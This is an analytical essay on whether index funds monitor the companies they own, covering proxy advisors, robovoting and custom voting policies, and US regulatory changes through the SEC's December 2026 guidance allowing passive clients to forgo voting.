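*Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2021) compared how different funds voted at the same company in the same year, so differences between the companies each fund owned could not explain the result. When management and the proxy advisor ISS agreed, index funds and active funds voted alike. When the two disagreed, index funds were 10.1 percentage points more likely to side with management, and on pay the gap was 11.3 points. Index funds with low expenses sided with management more often than those with high expenses,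 as the fee arithmetic would suggest.

Private conversations with management are a poor explanation for the voting gap. If index funds supported management because they had already won concessions in private, their extra support should mainly go to management's own proposals, which they could have helped to shape. But Heath and colleagues found that index funds also sided with management more often on other shareholders' proposals. And companies did not put fewer contentious proposals to a vote after index funds bought more of their shares. This doesn't prove that private conversations achieve nothing, since they are hard to observe.

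The researchers then asked whether companies change when index funds own more of them. Companies with high and low index ownership also differ in size and many other ways, so the researchers used the regular reshuffling of the Russell stock indexes rather than comparing the two groups directly. A company that moves between indexes gains or loses index fund owners for reasons that have little to do with how well it is governed, so its later changes can be compared with those at other companies.

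After an increase in index ownership, the link between top executives' pay and the share price weakened by 43 log points, or about 35%. Companies paid more in cash and less in stock and options. Boards became less independent, and shareholder proposals were 17% less likely to pass. Chief executives were no more or less likely to lose their jobs. When index ownership fell, the link between pay and the share price grew stronger.

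These findings contradict several earlier studies, including *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* by Appel, Gormley and Keim. Those studies credited index funds with improvements in areas from dividends and disclosure to competitive strategy. Heath and colleagues think the earlier work based on the Russell indexes was flawed because researchers had only an imprecise measure of the company size that determines which index a company joins, and the errors could bias their comparisons. Heath and colleagues' method avoids this problem, which is a good reason to give their results more weight.

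Index funds can still have real influence on particular issues, even if their average effect is weak. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the large managers affect who sits on boards through simple policies, such as encouraging companies to appoint women. Index funds' votes can also decide the outcome of a campaign that someone else starts. Macey (2026), in *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets*, says that their votes produced the sweeping board change at Exxon after a campaign by the investment firm Engine No. 1. Macey thinks index funds have too much say, but the case also illustrates what Gilson and Gordon mean by reticence, since the funds did not start the campaign but were willing to support it.

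### Whether size makes up for low fees

Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon (2018) are more optimistic because they think index funds compete with active funds as well as with each other. An active manager can beat the index by avoiding badly run companies. Index fund managers can reduce that advantage by improving those companies, and so keep customers who might otherwise leave.

Better governance at a company may not help index funds compete with active funds, because active funds that give the company more weight than the index does gain more from it. If a company makes up 1% of the index and 4% of an active fund, improving it raises the active fund's return by four times as much as the index fund's. Some active funds will beat the index whatever index fund managers do, and Bebchuk and Hirst add that many investors who leave active funds are choosing between index funds.

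Size might also make monitoring more efficient, because a team can study a question about executive pay once and apply the answer at thousands of companies. Fisch and colleagues also point out that many hedge funds, which study companies in far more depth, don't have dramatically more employees than the large managers' stewardship teams. They cite Pershing Square, which had cut its staff to 46. But it managed less than $10 billion and had only two holdings worth more than $1 billion, while BlackRock had 448 holdings of at least that size in the S&P 500 alone.

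Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that even low fees give the largest managers a better incentive to be informed than most other shareholders have. They also think the task is smaller than it looks from the number of ballots. They estimate that the contested votes that could really matter probably number in the low two digits each year, and companies publish much of the information needed to decide them. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that ordinary pay votes matter too, because companies design pay to avoid a large vote against it.

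Much of this disagreement comes from using different comparisons, so both sides can be right. In the earlier example, the manager of a $500 million holding gains about $50,000 from a 1% improvement, while an individual with $10,000 of the same stock gains $100. The manager therefore has 500 times as much reason to be informed as the individual, as Kahan and Rock would expect. But that is only a hundredth as much as the fund's investors would want, which is Bebchuk and Hirst's complaint.

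Active funds are probably the fairest comparison for index funds, since much of the money in index funds would otherwise be in active ones. In a single year, investors took $340 billion out of active funds in the United States and put $533 billion into passive ones, according to *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (Lund, 2017). The voting evidence from Heath and colleagues counts against index funds when they are compared with active funds.

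Lund concludes that passive funds should not vote at all. If a fund pays for careful research, it adds costs that its low-fee model can't easily support. If it votes without thinking, it may harm its own investors and other shareholders. Lund argues that either choice could breach the fund's fiduciary duty, and that a law restricting passive funds from voting would leave them and their investors better off. Such a law would also give more weight to shareholders who had studied the company.

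This argument is weaker if index fund managers do think about their votes. Bebchuk and Hirst believe they do, though less than their investors would want. Ending index fund voting also would not always make boards more accountable. It would remove a group that tends to side with management on contentious questions, but if Macey is right about Exxon, the directors whom Engine No. 1 defeated would have kept their seats. Other proposals would restrict index fund voting without ending it. One would make funds copy the votes of other shareholders, while *Opt-In Stewardship* proposes tying a fund's right to vote to how well informed it is.

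Bebchuk suggests that managers pass stewardship costs on to their investors and set up a joint research service to look for underperforming companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*. Investors, who receive nearly all of the fund's gain from this work, would then pay for it. If all the large managers contributed, none could undercut the others by leaving the research to them. But a joint service would not remove the business ties or the fear of a backlash, so managers might still be reluctant to act on what it found.

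### Two voting teams at each manager

Under political and regulatory pressure, the managers have instead divided their voting power. The 2026 season was the first in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each had two stewardship teams, according to Crozier and colleagues. Each team sets its own policies, casts its own votes and talks to companies separately.

Each team votes only some of the manager's shares, so it is less likely to vote more than 5% of any company's stock. An even split of Vanguard's 9.3% stake in NVIDIA, for example, would give each team about 4.7%. Staying below 5% matters more now that the SEC has revised its guidance on when an investor is trying to influence control. A large manager that presses a company on an issue, and might vote against it over that issue, is now more likely to have to file Schedule 13D. Crozier and colleagues say the guidance has already discouraged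 conversations between index fund managers and companies.

Splitting a manager's voting between two teams does not improve the incentive to monitor. The manager's share of any gain stays the same, and having two teams research a ballot costs more than having one do it. Crozier and colleagues expect the teams' policies to diverge, which would make votes harder to predict and perhaps less favourable to management. They work for Innisfree, a firm that helps companies win shareholder votes and benefits when the results are uncertain. So far, the firm has found that a manager's two teams often vote the same way.

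## Proxy advisors and votes that follow them automatically

Many fund managers hold shares in thousands of companies but can't afford a stewardship team like BlackRock's, so they rely on ISS or Glass Lewis for voting advice. ISS opened in 1985 and has more than 3,000 clients, while Glass Lewis opened in 2003 and has about 1,300. Lux's *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (2026), a review from Georgetown University, puts their combined share of the US market at more than 90%. Letters from SEC staff helped the business grow by encouraging managers to rely on outside advice.

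Some subscribers read the advice and make up their own minds. Others let software vote as the advisor recommends.

### How a guideline becomes a vote

Each firm writes general voting guidelines and applies them to thousands of companies. The standard version is called the firm's benchmark policy. Glass Lewis's benchmark, for example, uses a cutoff of five board seats to judge whether a director is too busy.

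Suppose a fund owns shares in a company where one nominee sits on seven boards. Glass Lewis's researchers record the number, and the firm applies its guideline and recommends a vote against the nominee in its report to clients. When the fund opens its ballot on Viewpoint, Glass Lewis's voting platform, every item is already filled in with the firm's recommendation, including "against" for that nominee. The fund can change any of these votes, but if it does nothing, Viewpoint submits the ballot on a date the fund chose in advance, usually four days before the meeting.

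*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) is based on Glass Lewis's anonymised records of how 25,046 funds voted at US companies from 2011 to 2017. The average fund submitted only 36% of its ballots by hand.

A client can also pay for a custom policy. According to Glass Lewis' *Custom Policy for Proxy Voting*, an analyst sets up the client's own guidelines in a "rules engine", software that applies them to the firm's data on companies. Under a standard rule, the advisor might recommend a vote against the chair of the nominating committee whenever a board has too few women. A client could limit that rule to companies whose share returns trail their peers', and vote against the chair of the board instead if the committee chair is not up for election. Advisors also sell cheaper ready-made policies for particular kinds of investor, such as Catholic institutions or public pension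 funds.

Robovoting means automatically voting as a proxy advisor recommends, without reviewing each item. A fund can robovote using either benchmark or custom advice, which makes the practice hard to count.

### How many investors robovote

In the Manhattan Institute study *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, Paul Rose of Ohio State University looked for investors who almost never disagreed with a proxy advisor. According to Lux's account of the study, 114 institutions managing $5 trillion in total agreed with ISS or Glass Lewis on at least 99.5% of ballot items in 2020. About 95% of items are uncontroversial, so an investor who agreed on all of those could reject the advice on one contested item in ten and still meet the threshold. Even so, few investors who studied the contested items would agree with one firm that often.

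Rose's method can't detect funds that automatically follow their own custom policies, and custom policies are very common. In the Glass Lewis records, about 80% of funds received custom recommendations. Clients with custom policies held around 76% of the shares that all clients voted, and ISS reported a similar figure of 86% for its own clients in 2022.

Hu, Malenko and Zytnick could not see the custom recommendations, so they inferred them from ballots that the platform had apparently submitted automatically. These ballots matched the benchmark on every item 95.4% of the time for funds using the benchmark policy, but only 74.5% of the time for funds with custom policies. For the custom funds, the figure fell to 58.6% at meetings with an environmental or social proposal. Overall, about a quarter of the custom funds' automatic ballots departed from the benchmark, probably without anyone at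 the fund reviewing the meeting, although researchers have often treated such departures as a sign that an investor did its own research.

A custom robovote is better than a benchmark robovote in that it reflects the investor's general views, but in both cases nobody at the fund has asked whether the rule makes sense for the particular company.

### Whether custom policies save attention or replace it

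A fund that writes its own voting rules, known as a custom policy, might stop reading ballots or might use the time saved to study the important ones. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick found evidence of both. Within the same fund family, funds with custom policies voted by hand less often than funds without them. But funds with custom policies increased their manual voting more sharply when a meeting was contentious, for example because an activist was involved or an advisor opposed management. They can also set detailed alerts for the topics or companies they care about most.

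Manual voting is an imperfect measure of attention, because a person can vote without reading anything. It still seems to reflect some attention, since funds that used the benchmark departed from it more often when they voted manually.

The researchers also modeled when a fund would buy custom advice. Suppose a proposal is worth either +1 or −1 to all shareholders, and the advisor judges which it is correctly with probability *p*. The fund also cares about something else, such as environmental oversight, which adds β to the proposal's value if the company does well on it and nothing if it doesn't. When the advisor thinks the proposal is bad, its expected value to shareholders in general is 1 − 2*p*. Custom advice can differ from the benchmark only if β is greater than 2*p* − 1, so that the fund's own concern outweighs this expected loss. If the advisor is right 80% of the time, β has to be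 above 0.6. A fund with weaker views would be paying for the same recommendations it already gets.

For a fund just above the line, a conflict between the two recommendations shows that the decision is close, which makes research more worthwhile. In the model, this works only for β below 2(2*p* − 1)/(1 + *p*), which is about 0.67 in the example. A fund with stronger views does less research once it has custom advice. The range in which research becomes more worthwhile is very narrow, so the case that custom policies improve attention depends mostly on the alerts and the time saved.

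### Why influence is hard to measure

When ISS opposes a pay plan and many investors vote against it, some may have followed ISS, while others may have read the plan and disliked it for the same reasons. Investors may also influence ISS, because an advisor wants to sell recommendations that its customers like. In a model by Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu (2025), advisory firms tailor their advice to the preferences of the average investor.

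Simple comparisons can't separate these explanations. Copland, Larcker and Tayan studied 713 institutional investors and found that they voted 95.3% of their shares for pay plans that ISS endorsed, compared with 67.6% for plans it opposed. Some of that gap must exist because the plans ISS opposed were worse.

Lux argues that individual investors can help show whether ISS sways votes or the proposals it opposes are just obviously bad, since most individuals never see its recommendations. Brav, Cain and Zytnick found that ISS opposition was associated with a 50.7-point drop in support among institutions but only a 1.8-point drop among individuals. Lux reasons that if the proposals were obviously bad, individuals would have turned against them too. But individuals who vote tend to back management and may not study the proposals closely, so they might miss a bad pay plan that an institution would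 spot without ISS's help. Lux also points out that the three largest index fund managers often disagree with ISS on contested items, which they presumably wouldn't do if its advice were plainly correct. But they have other reasons to side with management, including their business ties.

In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Shen (2016) made a better comparison, between companies just either side of a cutoff in ISS's guidelines. Companies on one side were more likely to get a negative recommendation on pay. Those close to the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so the recommendation is the likely cause of any sudden drop in support there. Using this method, called a regression discontinuity design, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative ISS recommendation reduced support for executive pay by 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011.

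This is the most convincing estimate of ISS's influence, but it applies only to pay votes from about fifteen years ago at companies near the cutoff. It is close to the raw gap that Copland and colleagues found, which suggests that much of the raw gap on pay could be due to ISS's influence.

A loss of 25 points is rarely enough to defeat a pay plan. Average support is about 92%, so a typical plan would still pass with about 67%. But according to the practitioners Kumar and McGowan, boards come under pressure to explain themselves when support is between 50% and 70%, so an advisor with that much influence can get a board's attention even when the plan passes.

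Whether proxy advisors' influence is harmful depends on the quality of their advice. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that an advisor makes votes better informed only if its information is precise enough. Otherwise, investors rely on it too much and do too little research of their own.

### Whether ISS lost influence in 2026

Two consultancies that sell advice to companies disagree about whether proxy advisors are losing influence. Carter and Carlock of Teneo conclude in *Staying Alive* (2026) that ISS's influence has not waned and that companies still need to pay close attention to its policies. Crozier and colleagues of Innisfree think the advisors are losing influence.

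Only Teneo offers systematic figures. It compared support for items at S&P 500 meetings from January to June when ISS sided with management and when it did not.

| Item | ISS against management, 2025 | ISS against management, 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 | Gap in support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say-on-pay | 9.2% | 8.3% | 26 points | 28 points |
| Unopposed directors | 2.5% | 3% | 13.3 points | 12.6 points |
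| Governance proposals from shareholders | 55% | 66% | 35 points | 23 points |
| Social proposals from shareholders | 15% | 13% | 18 points | 24 points |
| Environmental proposals from shareholders | None | 6% | No comparison | 30 points |

The gap grew where ISS went against management less often and shrank where it did so more often. Changes in ISS's selectivity could produce this pattern even if its influence stayed the same. If it opposes only the worst pay plans, investors will dislike those plans more on average, whether or not they read ISS's reports. The 30-point gap on environmental proposals is also based on only two proposals that ISS supported. The figures are good evidence that ISS's influence did not collapse in 2026, but they can't show whether it rose or fell slightly.

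ISS now supports a much smaller share of social and sustainability proposals. It supported 46% of social proposals in both 2023 and 2024, before the drop in the table. Its support for a wider group of sustainability proposals fell from 39% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, according to research by the advisory firm SquareWell reported in IPE (2026), a magazine for pension investors. Glass Lewis's support fell less, from 26% to 21%. SquareWell thinks political and legal pressure may partly explain the decline. If so, politicians have already influenced the recommendations that robovoting funds follow, without changing any of those funds' policies.

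### Criticisms and replies

The most serious complaint is about conflicts of interest. ISS sells voting advice to investors and consulting to the companies whose ballots it judges, so a company might buy the consulting in the hope of a better recommendation. ISS replies that it has a firewall between the two businesses, which keeps their information separate and sets rules on contact between their staff. Glass Lewis does not sell this kind of consulting.

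Tao Li tested whether the conflict affects ISS's advice by looking at what happened when Glass Lewis began to cover a company. ISS then became tougher on its likely consulting clients than on other companies. Lux slightly overstates this result by taking it as proof that ISS had been lenient for commercial reasons until a rival's reports made the leniency easier to notice. ISS does not publish its client list, so Li treated the 1,000 largest companies in the Russell 3000 as likely clients, and the result might partly reflect how ISS treats large companies. Publishing the list, as Lux recommends, would allow a direct test.

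Axcelis told the SEC that ISS opposed its employee stock plan shortly before the annual meeting and then offered to help it model alternatives. Garmin complained that ISS gave it a poor governance assessment with little explanation, and said that useful guidance seemed to require a large consulting fee. Both companies had received unfavorable assessments, and neither case proves that ISS's advice was wrong. But they show why a firewall may not be enough, since a negative recommendation can create demand for consulting even if the two staffs never speak.

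Companies also complain about mistakes. The American Council for Capital Formation, a free-market think tank, found 107 filings from 2016 to 2018 in which companies disputed an advisor's work. The companies alleged 39 factual errors, 51 analytical errors and 49 "material disputes". The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members use the advice, says most of the alleged errors are disagreements about method. 107 filings in three years is a small number for firms that cover thousands of companies a year, though some companies may not have bothered to file. Outsiders find it hard to check the accuracy of the advice. The Manhattan Institute has criticised the leading advisors for not publishing how they develop their guidelines or whether they test them.

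Critics also object that one house view can't suit every investor. In 2024 the medical device company AtriCure asked shareholders to protect its officers from some lawsuits, as Delaware law had recently allowed. Glass Lewis recommended against the proposal and ISS recommended in favour. Reasonable people could disagree, and Lux complains that Glass Lewis imposed one answer on all of its roughly 1,300 clients. The Glass Lewis records make that unlikely, since they show that most funds already used custom policies. However, some of those policies change only a few rules and may have kept the benchmark's position on this question.

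Custom policies are also the advisors' main answer to the charge that two firms have too much power. Steven Friedman, ISS's general counsel, told Congress in 2023 that its recommendations "flow from the client's chosen policies and guidelines". This is a fair reply to the claim that two firms dictate how everyone votes, but a weaker one to concerns about competition, because an investor who dislikes both firms has few alternatives. Some very large investors can build a replacement. In 2026 JPMorgan's asset managers replaced outside advisors with an AI system, and Wells Fargo moved to its own voting system.

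### The executive order and the lawsuits

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, "Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors." The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse owns ISS, and a Canadian private equity firm owns Glass Lewis. The order worked through federal agencies instead of regulating the advisors directly. It told the SEC to review its rules and consider requiring more disclosure about recommendations, methods and conflicts, especially on diversity and on environmental and social matters. It also asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department to consider action.

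The SEC has limited power to regulate the advice itself. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2020 rules on proxy advisors, holding that a voting recommendation is not a "solicitation" under the law the agency had relied on. Requiring advisors to register as investment advisers, another idea in the order, would change little at the two big firms, because ISS has already registered and Glass Lewis has said it will.

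Federal agencies have therefore focused much of their pressure on possible harm to competition and on the investors who buy the advice. The Federal Trade Commission opened two investigations into whether the two firms' dominance harms competition. The Justice Department cited "significant competition concerns" in withdrawing a 1987 letter in which it said it would not take enforcement action against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. The Labor Department has warned that advisors and the managers who rely on them may breach their duties to retirement savers if they consider environmental, social or diversity factors.

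Daly (2026), the SEC official in charge of fund regulation, questioned in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* whether a manager who routinely follows standard recommendations without independent analysis has met its duty to clients, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On December 2, 2026, the SEC published new guidance for managers, the *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which repeats that a manager should review how its proxy advisor handles conflicts. The next day, SEC chair Paul Atkins urged managers to rely less on any single source of advice and said they remain responsible for votes they cast with an advisor's help, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

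Several states have gone after the advisors themselves. Crozier and colleagues describe where the cases stood in June 2026:

- Texas passed a law requiring advisors to disclose when a recommendation rests on non-financial factors. ISS and Glass Lewis won a preliminary injunction against its enforcement, and the case continued. Texas also sued both firms, alleging that they misled investors by putting their own agenda first.
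- Florida sued both firms for deceptive practices and for restraining trade.
- Indiana and Kansas passed laws that apply when an advisor recommends a vote against management. The advisor must disclose whether it considered anything beyond financial analysis. ISS and Glass Lewis sued to block these requirements, while Egan-Jones, a smaller rival, said it would comply from July.

Some of these measures could make votes less independent. The laws in Indiana and Kansas place a burden on opposing management but not on supporting it. The Texas law also requires an advisor that gives clients materially different advice to notify those clients, the company and the state attorney general. Critics have long complained that advisors give all clients the same advice, and this rule would make it more burdensome to give different advice.

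Three bills in Congress would add federal requirements, and one would limit robovoting. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick warn that restricting automatic submission could backfire. Custom policies save less time if a fund must submit every ballot by hand, so some funds might return to the benchmark policy. A small team might also spend its time confirming routine votes instead of studying a merger.

### The end of Glass Lewis's house view

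Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing benchmark recommendations in 2027. Clients will choose a custom or ready-made policy, and a single report will show four perspectives on each ballot. ISS has made smaller changes. It applied about 480 custom policies in 2025. It has also introduced Gov360, which provides research without a recommendation, and Custom Lens, which lets clients adjust the data and methods behind the advice they receive.

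A client's choice of policy can make a large difference. In figures Glass Lewis has published, its benchmark policy opposed 2.1% of directors, while its ready-made policy for public pension funds opposed 18.5%. On executive pay, the benchmark policy opposed 10.7% of proposals, the pension policy 22.8% and a climate policy 58.3%. Both advisors now also sell policies that usually support management.

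Clients with money and staff will probably write their own rules, as most large ones already do. Clients without them may choose a ready-made policy and let the platform vote. In the older Glass Lewis records, only 1.4% of funds used ready-made policies, perhaps because there were just five, but those funds submitted most of their ballots automatically. If former benchmark clients behave the same way, ending the benchmark will spread their votes across several policies but won't lead more of them to read the ballot.

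## The legal duty to vote, and when a fund may decline

Many managers think the law obliges them to vote on everything, which is partly why funds submit ballots that nobody on their staff has read. American regulators have never quite required managers to vote on everything. There are three separate questions: whether a manager has to take on voting, whether a manager who does so has to vote on every item, and how much care each vote requires.

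### How voting became a duty

ERISA, a 1974 law, requires the people who run private pension plans in the United States to act prudently and solely for their members' benefit. In 1988 the Labor Department, which enforces the law, wrote to the cosmetics company Avon Products that managing a plan's shares includes voting them. Voting therefore carries the same fiduciary duty as buying and selling. The people who run a plan must also monitor how their investment managers vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on the Exercise of Shareholder Rights* (2026).

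The SEC followed in 2003 with rule 206(4)-6, which applies to "investment advisers", the legal term for firms that manage other people's portfolios. Under the rule, an adviser commits a fraudulent practice if it votes clients' shares without written policies reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in the clients' best interest. In 2009 the SEC settled a case against Intech Investment Management, whose policies did not explain how it would handle conflicts between its own interests and its clients'.

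The 2003 rule does not require a manager to accept voting authority. But if a client gives a manager broad discretion over a portfolio and the contract doesn't mention voting, the SEC treats the authority as implied, so a manager who doesn't want it has to say so.

In its 2003 explanation of the rule, the SEC said that the duty of care required an adviser to vote client proxies. It also said that an adviser who missed some votes would not necessarily breach that duty, and that not voting might serve the client better when the cost exceeded the expected benefit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, the text of Brian Daly's January 2026 speech, includes both passages. Managers mostly acted on the first. Daly complained that their policies now almost universally combine "votes have value" with "we will vote all proxies".

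SEC staff then gave managers a reason to buy outside advice. In two 2004 letters to the proxy advisors Egan-Jones and ISS, the staff indicated that a manager with a conflict of interest could avoid it by relying on an independent advisor's recommendations. For example, a manager that ran a company's retirement plan could follow the advisor when voting on the chief executive's pay. Many managers also followed advisors on ordinary votes where they had no conflict, and Daly conceded that the SEC had been too slow to step in. The staff withdrew both letters in September 2018. Since 2019 the SEC's position has been that outside advice may reduce a conflict, but the manager must still disclose it, get the client's consent and vote in the client's interest.

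### How much care a vote requires

The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) is the fullest American statement of a manager's voting duties. A manager needs a reasonable understanding of what the client wants, and has to investigate enough to avoid voting on materially wrong or incomplete information. The amount of investigation needed depends on the item. A general policy may be sufficient for a routine vote on an auditor, while a merger or a contested board election may call for a study of the particular company. A manager with several funds should also consider whether one policy suits them all, since a growth fund and a fund that invests for dividends may be better served by different votes at the same company.

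The SEC suggested that managers who use a proxy advisor sample the votes its software has filled in before the advisor submits them, and arrange to consider late information, such as a company's reply to a recommendation. Managers should also consider whether the advisor has competent staff, sound methods and a way of correcting errors, and whether it discloses what a company has paid it for consulting.

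These checks are a fairly weak constraint on robovoting. The SEC mostly listed things a manager "could" do or "should consider", said its examples were only some of the ways to comply, and set no minimum sample. The average fund voted on 1,504 separate proposals at US companies in the 2017 season, so even a manager who sampled conscientiously would leave most of them unread.

In 2020 the SEC voted three to one to add a supplement on automatic voting, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Supplements Guidance to Investment Advisers About Proxy Voting Responsibilities* (2020). The SEC asked managers to consider what happens if a company publishes new information after the software has filled in a ballot, and whether clients know how much of the voting is automatic. Automatic voting therefore remained legal as long as the manager supervised it.

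A manager with voting authority doesn't have to use it every time. The 2019 guidance allows two exceptions. First, the manager may decide that not voting is better for the client, for instance because a foreign meeting would require a translator or a trip abroad, but it can't simply neglect to vote. Second, the manager and client may agree in advance on limits. A client could have its manager vote only on mergers and contested elections, or skip any vote unlikely to materially affect the value of the investment. They could also agree that the manager will normally vote as the company's own management recommends.

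### Pension rules that changed with each administration

The Labor Department has revised its position on pension plans repeatedly since the Avon letter, usually after a change of president.

| Year | Labor Department's position |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Plans may try to influence companies if they expect the gain in value to exceed the cost |
| 2008 | Plans may consider only the economic value of their investment when they vote |
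| 2016 | Mostly restores the 1994 position, because the 2008 wording had discouraged voting |
| 2018 | Plans that spend money to influence companies may need a written comparison of costs and gains |
| 2020 | Plans need not vote every item, and must keep records of the votes they cast |
| 2022 | Removes the statement that plans need not vote every item, and the specific record-keeping rule |
| 2026 | Reaffirms that voting is a fiduciary act, and treats some proxy advisors as fiduciaries |

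The 2020 rule also contained two safe harbours, meaning conduct the department would accept as compliant. A plan could limit its voting to proposals substantially related to the company's business or likely to materially affect the investment. It could also skip votes at companies that made up less than a set share of its assets. The 2022 rule removed both safe harbours.

Twenty-five states sued to block the 2022 rule. Congress voted to cancel it, but President Biden vetoed the measure, and a federal judge upheld the rule in February 2025. The Trump administration then announced that it would stop defending the rule, which has not been repealed, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOL Guidance Creates New ERISA Risks for Proxy Advisory Arrangements*. The Labor Department lists a replacement among its most important planned regulations, as October Three's *DOL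 2026 ERISA agenda* describes, and three bills in Congress would write into law that plans need not vote every proxy.

Throughout these revisions, a plan's votes had to serve its members' financial interests, and no version flatly required a vote on every item. The revisions changed whether a cautious trustee would feel safer voting or abstaining. A&O Shearman's *Flagrant or Technical* recounts that in 2008 the department warned plans that they risked breaking the law if they used votes to pursue public policy aims. In 2022 the department worried that plans were avoiding votes that affected their returns.

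The department issued its latest statement on April 1, 2026, in response to President Trump's order on proxy advisors (for background, see October Three's *DOL issues proxy voting guidance*). According to Morgan Lewis' *Proxy Voting Under ERISA* (2026), the statement repeated the Avon position and extended it to the advisors. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that a proxy advisor becomes a fiduciary if it has discretion and control over a plan's voting policies or how its votes are cast. An advisor that votes a plan's shares under its own house policy seems close to meeting that test. Carrying out a client's detailed instructions involves less discretion, which gives advisors another reason to prefer custom policies.

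The legal form of a fund can determine whether pension law (ERISA) or the SEC's rule governs a saver's shares. Vanguard's Institutional 500 Index Trust, where the worker put $1,000, is a collective trust, and ERISA ordinarily treats the trust's shares as the pension plan's own assets. If the plan had instead bought a mutual fund tracking the same index, the plan's asset would be its units in the fund, and ERISA would not cover votes on the underlying shares.

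### Daly's case for voting less

Daly, speaking for himself and not for the Commission, argued in January 2026 that many managers vote because it feels safer than not voting. Some use computer models to choose shares and say that votes on directors or social questions have nothing to do with their strategy, but they vote anyway, often by leaving a proxy advisor's default settings in place. An index fund's main task is to match the performance of an index, and Daly thought its managers and board should ask whether taking sides on corporate questions fits that task.

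Daly thought that managers who research the companies they own should generally vote on fundamental matters, and that some passive funds might need a neutral policy so that meetings could reach a quorum. He would find it "hard to second-guess" a manager and client who agreed not to vote, as long as they disclosed the decision properly and the manager otherwise met its duties.

He also argued that ordinary investors pay for a system in which proxy advisors press social and political views on companies. The voting record gives this limited support. Most Glass Lewis clients already used custom policies years ago, and no environmental or social proposal passed at a Russell 3000 company in the first half of 2026. His point about default settings is stronger, because many ballots are submitted with the default votes unchanged.

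For managers who keep voting, Daly recommended AI. He imagined an agent that could read hundreds of proxy statements, assess them against the manager's stated values and produce recommendations almost for free. According to the text on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he said the AI should support human judgment and not replace it. Someone has to train the agents and review their output, and any use must take account of transparency, auditability (being able to check afterwards how the system reached a vote) and the manager's fiduciary duties.

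Meeting the review condition could use up much of the saving. BlackRock's spring ballots come to about 1,400 proposals for each member of its stewardship team. Checking the AI recommendation on each proposal for five minutes would take each person about 117 hours, or three working weeks. Spending an hour on each would take nearly three times the working hours in a quarter. Daly did not specify how thorough a review should be, so a manager could nominally meet his conditions by checking a small sample, much as the 2019 guidance allows for proxy advisors.

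### What the December 2026 supplement allows

In December 2026 the SEC gave Daly's argument official backing in Release IA-7041, a supplement to the 2019 guidance. It is aimed particularly at clients with "passive investment strategies", which the SEC defines to include index tracking, formula-based value investing and other quantitative or systematic strategies. A manager and such a client may agree on any of these arrangements:

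- The manager does not vote at all, even on a merger or a contested board election.
- The manager votes only "abstain", which helps the company reach a quorum.
- The manager votes only on specified matters, or only for a set period.

According to Almazora's *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (2026), a manager that already has full voting authority can narrow it. The SEC also accepted mirror voting and pass-through voting as alternatives. It suggested that managers and clients consider whether such arrangements would reduce fees and conflicts of interest, particularly in passive funds.

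The 2019 guidance already allowed managers to agree not to vote, so the main change is in emphasis. In 2019 the SEC warned managers with voting authority that they could not meet their duties "by merely refraining from voting". Now a manager deciding whether to vote for a passive client should ask whether accepting that authority would be inconsistent with the client's investment objectives, including those a fund has disclosed. Index fund managers, who once had to justify not voting, may now feel they have to justify voting.

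All these arrangements require full and fair disclosure and the client's informed consent, which can be implicit, depending on the circumstances. The manager's client is the fund, so nobody has to ask savers for their consent, though they can read the fund's disclosures and move their money. A mutual fund's board decides how much voting authority to give the manager.

Lower fees are unlikely to be a good reason to stop voting. Bebchuk and Hirst estimate that Vanguard's spending on stewardship was equal to about 0.18% of its fees and expenses. If that share also applied to the index trust, cutting stewardship would save the worker about a fiftieth of a cent a year on $1,000. Reducing conflicts of interest could be worth more. A manager that never votes has no reason to go easy on the companies whose retirement plans it runs, and gives politicians less to object to. EconoTimes reports that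 SEC chair Paul Atkins said the aim was to match votes to clients' objectives, not to raise or lower the number of votes.

### A badly run company and a fund that does not vote

Suppose an index fund owns 5% of a company worth $10 billion, a stake of $500 million. The chief executive has wasted money on acquisitions, and a challenger nominates three new directors. The fund can't sell while the company is in the index. The fund's board and manager agreed last year that the manager would not vote, and the fund disclosed this to investors.

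The manager appears to have breached no duty. It never accepted authority over the vote, so neither rule 206(4)-6 nor the duty to investigate the candidates applies. A client can't waive the manager's general fiduciary duty, but its scope depends on what the two have agreed. The fund keeps the right to vote, and its board could cast the ballot itself or appoint someone else to do so. But the board of a large index fund has even less capacity than a stewardship team to study one company.

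A manager with full voting authority would find it much harder to decline to vote, because it would have to conclude that voting would cost the client more than it was worth. Suppose the share price would rise by 10% if the challenger won, and there is a one in 20 chance that the fund's votes will decide the result. Voting for the challenger is then worth $2.5 million to the fund on average. Two weeks of research by one employee, at the $300,000 a year Bebchuk and Hirst assume, would cost about $12,000, so the research is clearly in the fund's interest.

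The manager might not want to vote. At the Vanguard trust's fee, its own expected gain would be only about $2,600, which is less than the cost of researching the vote properly. An agreement not to vote relieves it of that work. The SEC's approach relies on the fund's board to notice this difference in interests before agreeing.

A narrower agreement would deal with this case by letting the manager keep authority to vote only on mergers and contested elections. It would not help at a badly run company that nobody challenges, where shareholders can protest only by voting against an unopposed director or a pay plan.

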